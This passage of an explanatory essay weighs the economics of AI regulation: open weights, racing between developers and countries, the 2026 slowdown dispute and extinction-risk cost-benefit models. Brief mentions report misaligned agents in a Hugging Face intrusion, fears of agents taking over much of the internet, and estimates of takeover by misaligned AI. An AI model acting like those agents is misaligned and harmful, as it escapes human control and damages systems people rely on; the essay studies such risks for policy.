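Fixing software flaws reduces the harm a later release can do, which is valuable even if the test reveals nothing new. In Gans's model, if the harm d falls from 3 to 2, the limit for a full permanent release rises from 0.21 to 0.34. A staged release that gives defenders a head start can therefore justify a wider release later.

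### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

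Publishing a model's weights can also make it harder to learn from how people use it. A company that hosts a model can look for signs of misuse, which is how Anthropic found the criminal who was using its coding agent for extortion. A company can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. But outside researchers can study a published model directly instead of relying on the developer's account.

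Permanence also benefits users. Nobody could have switched off a published model on the evening of 12 June. Hugging Face relied on a published model to investigate the attack on its servers.

The argument for caution in publishing a model's weights is strongest when the model can do something dangerous that no published model can do. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, publishing another one does little extra harm, and a rule against it would mostly burden honest users.

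A developer could host such a model first and publish the weights later. In Gans's example with a 25 per cent chance of harm, this raises the value of the release from 0.50 to 0.93, as long as people benefit as much from the hosted version and the trial reveals any harm. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published larger and larger versions over nine months and released the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

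A law could require a hosted trial before a developer publishes the weights of its most capable models. Companies and the public could use the model throughout, so they would lose much less than if it were kept off the market. But people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and a hosted trial would not show what they could then do with it. The developer would also have to run laboratory tests on a version without those safeguards before publishing the weights.

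## Competition between developers and between countries

A developer that spends longer testing its product can fall behind a rival that skips the tests. A rule that applies to all developers can relieve this pressure, but a rule that covers only one country may send business to another with lower standards.

### Two companies and one accident

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market that yields 200 million dollars in profit. If both test their products thoroughly, or both skip the tests, they split the profit equally. If only one skips them, it launches first and takes 150 million. Each company that skips the tests creates a 20 per cent chance of an accident that would wipe out both companies' profits. The table gives their expected profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

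| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 100, 100 | 40, 120 |
| A skips the tests | 120, 40 | 64, 64 |

A earns more by skipping the tests whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Each therefore skips them and earns 64 million, although each would earn 100 million if both tested. A law that made both companies test would leave each 36 million better off. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

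The dilemma disappears if accidents are likely enough. If each company that skipped the tests created a 60 per cent chance of an accident, each would do better to test, whatever the other did. If that chance were between one in three and one in two, each company would do best by copying the other, so they could end up either both testing or both skipping the tests.

A rule that raises companies' profits isn't necessarily good for society. The table leaves out customers, who may get the product later, and outsiders whom an accident would hurt. Companies that agree to fix prices also earn more, at their customers' expense.

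### Racing for a prize nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) argues that the dilemma gets worse with more companies. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

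When more than a certain number of companies are competing to build AGI, they keep racing even though building it has a negative expected value for the winner. For example, suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of bringing the winner 500 million dollars and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs every company 1 billion. The winner would lose 100 million on average, so each company would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out would lose 400 million on average, so it does better to join and have a chance of winning the 500 million.

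Companies have a reason to support regulation other than shutting out rivals. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that common constraints can reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Furman's suspicion of companies that ask for rules is reasonable, but their support alone doesn't show whether they want to relieve that pressure or shut out rivals.

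In the model, giving each company more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few companies, because they can do more safety work, but more likely when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in a market with only a few developers. Mergers could reduce the pressure to race, but they would also weaken the competition that keeps prices down.

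### When companies can hold back without a law

Companies can sometimes restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. The firms can race at full speed or keep level with safety research. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

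Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead the firms are, then:

**Pacing is possible if the yearly risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β)**

**Racing by both firms stops being stable if the yearly risk is above (1 − g)α**

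The first limit is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of slowing down. The second is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

Suppose α is 100 per cent a year, β is 80 per cent and safety research moves at half speed. Pacing is then impossible if the yearly risk is below 10 per cent, and racing by both firms is unstable if the risk is above 50 per cent. Between those levels, either pacing or racing can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

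In this example, two firms that care only about profit would keep racing at a yearly risk of 9 per cent, which would more likely than not end in disaster within eight years. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would hold back at a lower risk. Faster safety research would also help, lowering the two limits to 2 and 10 per cent at nine tenths of full speed.

Firms find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's progress. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and its rival can respond only once it finds out. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest such delay at which pacing can survive. With a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, the results for the same example are:

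| Yearly risk of disaster when racing | Longest hidden lead that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing is impossible |
| 12% | 3 months |
| 20% | 14 months |
| 30% | 30 months |
| 50% or more | Any length |

The figures depend on made-up growth rates, but they show why inspectors inside a company could matter so much. If the risk is 12 per cent, cutting the hidden lead from six months to two would make restraint possible without any limit on speed.

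In 2023 Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety targets and developers must hire a licensed private regulator to check that they meet them. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled the idea that year and found that it could easily fail. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the companies learn to behave just well enough to pass, and the regulators then have little reason to improve their methods. The three researchers recommended paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

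### A weak rule on the wrong company

A rule can also reduce safety if it covers only part of the supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for users such as hospitals. Each can make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

In a simple version, revenue equals the final level of safety. The two companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.50.

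Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.38, which it already exceeds. The developer then knows that the specialist must reach 0.38 even if the developer does nothing, so it stops spending on safety. The specialist does just enough to comply, and safety falls by about a quarter.

| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
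|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A stronger rule on both the developer and the specialist doubles safety, and both companies earn more. They could not have achieved this by promising each other to do more on safety, because the specialist would have gained by breaking its promise once the developer had done its part.

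Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this kind of model, some weak rule that applies only to the specialist will backfire however the two companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes it all. This result raises a concern about policies that start with existing sector rules, as the G20's Carolina Principles do, because those rules mostly apply to the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI.

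However, the result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. A developer that was already spending nothing on safety has nothing to cut, which is more likely when the harm falls on outsiders. A hospital can also write safety requirements into its contract with a developer, which would limit the backfiring. The model gives a good reason to check what developers do when a government regulates only their customers, but nobody has measured the effect in a real AI market.

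### When the activity moves abroad

Even a well-designed rule may achieve little if the risky work moves to another country. Let R₀ be the risk per unit of AI activity at home before the rule, R₁ the lower risk after it, and F the risk per unit abroad. If a share m of the activity moves, and F is higher than R₀, then:

**Total risk falls if m < (R₀ − R₁)/(F − R₁)**

Suppose a rule halves the risk from an activity at home from 10 to 5, and the same activity would carry a risk of 20 abroad. The rule lowers total risk as long as less than a third of the activity moves abroad. If a fifth moves, total risk falls from 10 to 8, so the rule loses most of its effect. If the risk abroad is 50, the rule raises total risk once more than a ninth of the activity moves.

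A rule that pushes AI development abroad can raise total risk only if development is more dangerous there than it was at home before the rule. People who say that regulation would only push AI development to China therefore need evidence both that much of it would move and that Chinese developers are more dangerous than lightly regulated American ones.

How much activity moves abroad depends on what the rule covers. A company can avoid a country's rule on training by training its models elsewhere, but a rule on sales still applies if the company sells to customers in that country. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, so a developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply if it kept selling them there.

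A large market can export its rules. Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, and expects it when following the strictest rule everywhere costs companies less than making a separate version for each market. Europe's privacy law had this effect only in part. In 2018 Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide, while Facebook changed its terms so that the law would not cover about 1.5 billion users outside Europe.

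Rules about how a developer trains and tests a model seem more likely to spread than rules about its features, because training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, while switching off a feature there is easy. Governments also copy each other, as New York and Illinois did when they built on California's frontier law. But European rules may not change how a Chinese company treats a model it sells only in China.

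### The American lead over China

A country with a longer lead can slow down more before its closest rival catches up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The group also estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

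These are judgements, but measurements of released models give a similar range. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared the dates on which American and Chinese models first reached the same level on a combined index of benchmarks. It found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

Such measurements miss models that companies haven't released. If American developers keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese developers do, the true lead is larger than measured. Chinese developers also learn from American models, by studying published methods and training on the models' answers, so their progress depends partly on American progress. This may be why the AI Futures Project expects a rival to take a year to close a gap of only four to eight months.

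Taken literally, the two estimates imply that if the leader stopped, the rival would advance at between a third and two thirds of the leader's present speed. The United States might therefore keep its lead even if it slowed to a third of full speed. This inference is rough, however, and theft of a leading model's weights could erase the lead overnight.

China also regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content and training data. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. For a public chatbot, this is closer to approval before release than anything in American law.

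But the assessments focus heavily on political content, and the rules exempt research and products that aren't offered to the public in China. A 2025 national framework discusses loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, which nobody can withdraw later. These facts make it plausible that F is higher than R₀ for the most serious risks, but nobody has measured either.

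Writers also disagree about whether countries face the same trap as companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity. That chance matters for countries for the same reason the chance of an accident matters in the two-company table. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China too. If so, secrecy would be a serious obstacle, because neither government can easily inspect the other's laboratories.

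### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

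Gans argued that supporters of a pause must explain what anyone would learn during it. Amodei answered that researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the models of 2023 because they were too weak, but that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

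- Each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for a slowdown, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The racing models predict such support if each leader wants to slow down but fears doing so alone. But a company can also praise a slowdown while it continues to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial pressure was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

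Karpf's point about who is ahead matters when designing a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms pace themselves, the leader waits while its rival catches up. A limit that slowed every company equally could instead preserve the leader's advantage.

Antitrust law, which generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict output, was also an obstacle to the second step. Lawfare had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

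The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Companies can legally slow down at the same time if each decides independently, and they can lobby together for a law. But a good motive would not necessarily make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

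Antitrust law therefore hinders coordination where it could help most. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could stop racing if each were confident that the other would too. The easiest way to gain that confidence is to talk to each other, which a cautious lawyer would advise against. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

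The Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

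Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Basu, Sacks treated the job as done. Sacks had long opposed Anthropic's approach, and in 2025 he accused the company of spreading fear to win regulation that favoured it.

Within weeks, voluntary coordination had produced promises about inspection and auditing. Inspection could make later restraint easier by reducing how far a company can secretly get ahead. But promising inspection, unlike promising to slow down, doesn't put a company at much of a disadvantage to its rivals.

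By the end of November, Amodei was calling for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants states to remain free to go further and developers to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

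Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026). But Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. One would expect such a gap if competition limits how far even a willing company will go alone.

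A statute would remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with each other. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and this kind of wait can accumulate across model generations, unlike a delay in releasing a product. If a developer built three generations of models in a year and waited 90 days each time, the waits would total about nine months, longer than the entire lead estimated by the AI Futures Project. The actual delay should be much shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as restricting its access to advanced chips.

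## Catastrophic risk in the calculation

People who want to slow AI down mostly fear a disaster far larger than the accidents that courts and insurers deal with, up to human extinction. In the net-benefit calculation, this risk is part of H, the extra expected harm from lighter rules, and even a tiny change in the probability of such a disaster can reverse the result.

In the earlier example, skipping a three-month test of a product worth 2 billion dollars a year came out 220 million dollars ahead. At 10 million dollars a life, the lives of all 340 million Americans are valued at 3,400 trillion dollars. A one-in-10-million chance of killing them all is too small for anyone to measure, but if skipping the test added that risk, it would add 340 million dollars of expected harm, and the test would be worth having.

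### How much danger growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for getting richer. Jones, an economist at Stanford whose paper appeared in a journal in 2024, supposes that AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g for as long as society runs it, and that each year of running it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should then:

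**Keep going while g/δ is greater than v**

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

With growth of 10 per cent, another year of AI adds about 10 per cent to consumption in every later year. It also risks the loss of all those years, each worth six times its consumption. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so it makes sense to continue. At an annual risk of 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent, and society should stop at once. The limit is about 1.7 per cent a year, where the expected loss equals the gain.

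As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When it is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and each doubling halves the remaining gap.

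| Risk aversion | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

Two people who agree about the growth and the danger can therefore disagree by a factor of eight about how much total risk to accept. Poorer people should also accept more risk. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5 and should tolerate an annual risk of up to 4 per cent.

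Jones calls the annual risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up". This is a serious problem for anyone using the model, because with log utility the answer falls from 40 years of AI at 1 per cent to none at 2 per cent, and nobody can tell which figure is closer to the real risk.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. Growth then rises permanently from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which adoption is still worthwhile.

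| What AI brings | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

If the coefficient of risk aversion is 2, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units of well-being, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore make a year at most a sixth better, which is too small a gain to justify risking many years of life.

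The value of longer lives has no such limit. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the second hundred years are as good as the first. After discounting the future at 1 per cent a year, that gain alone would justify a 25 per cent chance of extinction. The gain and the loss are both years of life, so being rich doesn't make the gain less valuable relative to the loss.

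Caring more about the distant future strengthens both effects. With infinite consumption, a risk aversion of 2 and a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 per cent if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. Part of that increase comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate constant while people live longer.

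The argument for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on its medical benefits. In these models, the productivity gains that some supporters of light-touch regulation emphasise justify at most a few per cent risk of catastrophe, unless utility is close to logarithmic.

But these thresholds compare AI with no AI, while most rules only delay it. Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI while safety research makes it less dangerous, but says delay may be the best choice as long as the risk can still be lowered.

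### How much to spend on safety

A sequel, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes that someone will develop AI anyway and examines how much it is worth paying to make it safer. It starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its output, mostly because people stayed at home to avoid a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of the population. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as great. At 10 million dollars a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than annual American output per head.

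How much of that to spend depends on how far the money reduces the risk. In the main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's output would remove half of that removable risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output each year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

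Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent and varying how effectively spending reduces it. The best amount to spend was at least 1 per cent of output in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent. The average was 8.1 per cent of output. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or when spending hardly reduces it. For example, the best amount falls to zero if the original risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures.

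One per cent of a 30-trillion-dollar economy is 300 billion dollars a year. The weak point is the assumption about how much spending on safety research reduces extinction risk, because nobody has measured this. Jones's simulations cover a wide range of possibilities, but he had to choose that range without measurements.

A supporter of light-touch regulation could accept all of this. Governments can pay for safety research without making any developer wait for permission, and Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund that research. Such spending can replace rules only if developers would use the research even when using it slowed them down.

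### A break-even for the United States

We can use the same price of a life to test whether a rule is worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs the United States 30 billion dollars a year, or about 88 dollars per person. At 10 million dollars a life, it is worth paying 88 dollars to cut a person's risk of death by about 1 in 110,000. The rule is therefore worth having if it lowers the yearly risk of extinction by at least that much.

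The earlier estimates of what a delay costs can go through the same calculation:

| Yearly cost | What might cost that much | Cut in yearly extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Duties costing 20 developers $5 million each | 1 in 34 million |
| $1.6 billion | A 30-day delay, on Acemoglu's productivity estimate | 1 in 2.1 million |
| $37 billion | A 30-day delay, on Goldman Sachs's estimate | 1 in 92,000 |
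| $450 billion | A one-year delay, on Goldman Sachs's estimate | 1 in 7,600 |

These figures count only Americans alive today. If the government also valued the other 8 billion or so people in the world at 1 million dollars each, the 30-billion-dollar rule would need to cut the risk by only about 1 in 380,000.

A rule's benefit depends on how much risk it removes, which can be much less than the total risk. If AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, the 30-billion-dollar rule needs to remove less than 1 per cent of that risk to justify its cost. If the chance is one in a million, the rule costs more than it saves even if it eliminates the risk.

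A rule can also increase the risk of catastrophe, for example by moving development to a less careful country. An increase of 1 in 110,000 per year would add expected harm equal to the rule's $30 billion cost.

Delay can cause deaths as well as economic losses. About 3.1 million Americans die each year. If AI would reduce that number by 1 per cent and a rule postponed the improvement by one year, about 31,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. That is the same expected loss of life as a 9-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone in the country. To make up for those deaths, the rule would have to remove at least that much extinction risk, about ten times as much as the 30-billion-dollar rule would have to remove.

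That comparison treats all deaths alike, although most people who die in a given year are old. If each of the 31,000 would have gained ten years, and the average American has 40 left, the threshold falls to just over 2 in 100,000. It falls further if clinical trials would hold up the treatments anyway, because a rule that delays a new model by a year would then delay the treatments by less than a year.

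### Waiting as a risk

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has warned about superintelligence for decades, focuses on deaths from delay. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that humans could control might cure ageing.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With x as the chance of failure, building it raises life expectancy if:

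**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The same formula would justify killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because the average is 42 years. Hardly anyone would accept that. Jones's models also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that this could be a reason to accept less risk.

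The choice is also rarely between now and never. If safety research reduces the danger over time, each year of waiting makes success more likely but some people die before it comes. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 50 per cent and falls by a fixed proportion each year. Under Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, without discounting, the best delays are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
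|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays should be longest when safety research works moderately well, because waiting isn't worthwhile if the research barely works and needn't last long if it works very well. Even in the moderate case, the calculation implies that everyone should accept a 19 per cent chance of death after nine years of work, because the potential benefit is so large.

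Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow after they solve the easier problems. In many of the paper's cases, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Tests during the pause help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

This argument only partly supports light-touch regulation. It favours few obstacles during development, but it also requires someone to stop the developer just when release would be most profitable. An approval requirement could force the developer to stop, while a voluntary pause would depend on the developer's restraint. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

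Better medicine reduces the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if ageing became 90 per cent slower within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a 10-year wait does now. That is a reason to regulate medical AI lightly, to speed it up, and superintelligence more strictly.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits the 97 per cent result better than the pause. A more basic limit is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. In an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. In 2003 he had argued that, if future generations count, very long delays can be worthwhile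 when they reduce the risk of extinction.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. If so, a developer's leaders could want to avoid extinction and still launch sooner than would be best for everyone.

### A year of safety research

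Gan, whose paper supplied the estimates of the American lead, calculates the possible benefits of a delay. In the model, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and researching safety. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, whether or not it kills everyone.

Running a powerful AI model is dangerous for every month it operates, and each step to a more powerful model brings further danger. Slowing down prolongs exposure to existing models without making each step safer. A delay therefore helps only if researchers learn enough during it to make later models safer.

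The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. If development runs at full speed, the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 per cent. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk stays below about 5 per cent and that no advance arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead.

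One way to keep both promises is to devote all computing power to safety research for a year, then follow the original path a year behind schedule. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the developer needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None |
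| Extra safety research, no delay to new capabilities | 51% | 11.5% of services over the 18 months |
| A year of safety research first | 8% | 13% of services over five years |

The middle row comes from a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Its policy is the closest of the three to what a light-touch regime might tolerate, because customers give up some computing power but every new capability arrives on time. But it leaves a far greater danger than the policy with a delay.

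Customers get no service at all for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is as small as 13 per cent only because AI becomes so much more valuable later. A company could hardly survive those months without help from a government or very patient investors. If safety research is as productive as the model's central case assumes, customers would lose 4.1 per cent of five-year services under a milder version that starts with 7.5 months of research.

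Gan doesn't value lives in terms of lost services, but the earlier break-even calculation allows a rough comparison. If the lost services were worth 2 trillion dollars to Americans, the policy would break even with a single cut of about 1 in 1,700 in the chance of extinction. The model's drop from 75 to 8 per cent is more than a thousand times larger, so the policy would still pass a cost-benefit test if the true danger were much lower.

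However, these inputs are judgements. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says the numbers "are not estimates". The figure for the productivity of safety research comes from the same group's view that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the danger to about 40 per cent. Another group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent.

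The regulator also cannot keep its promise if safety research is too unproductive. The policy in the table works as long as research is at least 69 per cent as productive as in Gan's central case. Below 57 per cent, no policy would allow the regulator to keep both promises.

Gan and Bostrom differ over when to pause. In Gan's main case, the best time is at the start, because early knowledge protects every later model. A pause near the end can raise the risk by keeping a dangerous model running. Waiting until month nine is better if safety research becomes three times as productive by then and half of the early findings go out of date. Bostrom's later pause relies on a similar jump in productivity. Researchers could test this by checking how well safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next.

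### Deciding without a probability

In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. James Broughel, an economist who favours lighter regulation, has accused people of using the same trick when they cite extinction risk as a reason to regulate AI.

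The accusation fits arguments that multiply a minute probability by trillions of possible future people. It fits the American break-even calculation much less well, because that counts only living people and puts the same price on a life as regulators do when they assess seat belts. A yearly risk of 1 in 110,000 is not absurdly small. It is about a thirteenth of an American's risk of dying in a road crash, which governments work hard to reduce.

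Broughel's comparison is more convincing about evidence. Officials can count road deaths before and after a new rule. If a rule cut the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 110,000, nobody would see the difference, so its supporters could claim success whatever happened. Supporters of faster AI can do the same by claiming it will save humanity from a future pandemic.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, also opposes regulating AI for existential risk, but for a more practical reason. He worries that restrictions would hold back careful developers while hostile governments carried on, and he wants governments to support research into safe AI instead. His objection can hold even if AI is very dangerous, because it concerns how much of the danger a rule would remove. It is weaker against rules that would only slightly reduce a country's lead.

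Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, usually defends cost-benefit analysis, but he accepts a form of precaution against catastrophes. He thinks that when nobody can assign probabilities, it can make sense to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He would use the rule only in limited circumstances, such as when the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it doesn't cost too much.

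If the worst outcome of light rules is extinction and the worst outcome of strict rules is a decade of lower incomes, maximin favours strict rules however unlikely extinction is. But strict rules could also end in extinction if a rival built a dangerous AI first, or if a pandemic struck that AI would have stopped under lighter rules. The worst outcomes are then equally bad, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either policy. People would have to compare how likely extinction is under each.

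Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments already have a legal duty to act despite the uncertainty. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law. Even if courts agreed, a duty to reduce the risk wouldn't determine how much benefit governments should give up to do so. A government might satisfy it with audits and funding for safety research.

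People can agree on a rule without agreeing on how much it reduces risk. Suppose one official thinks a set of duties would cut the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 and another thinks 1 in 10 million. Both should support the duties if they cost 100 million dollars a year, but they would disagree if the duties cost 30 billion. Unmeasured risk is therefore a better argument for cheap rules than for expensive ones, provided the cheap rules do some good.

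### What evaluators can rule out

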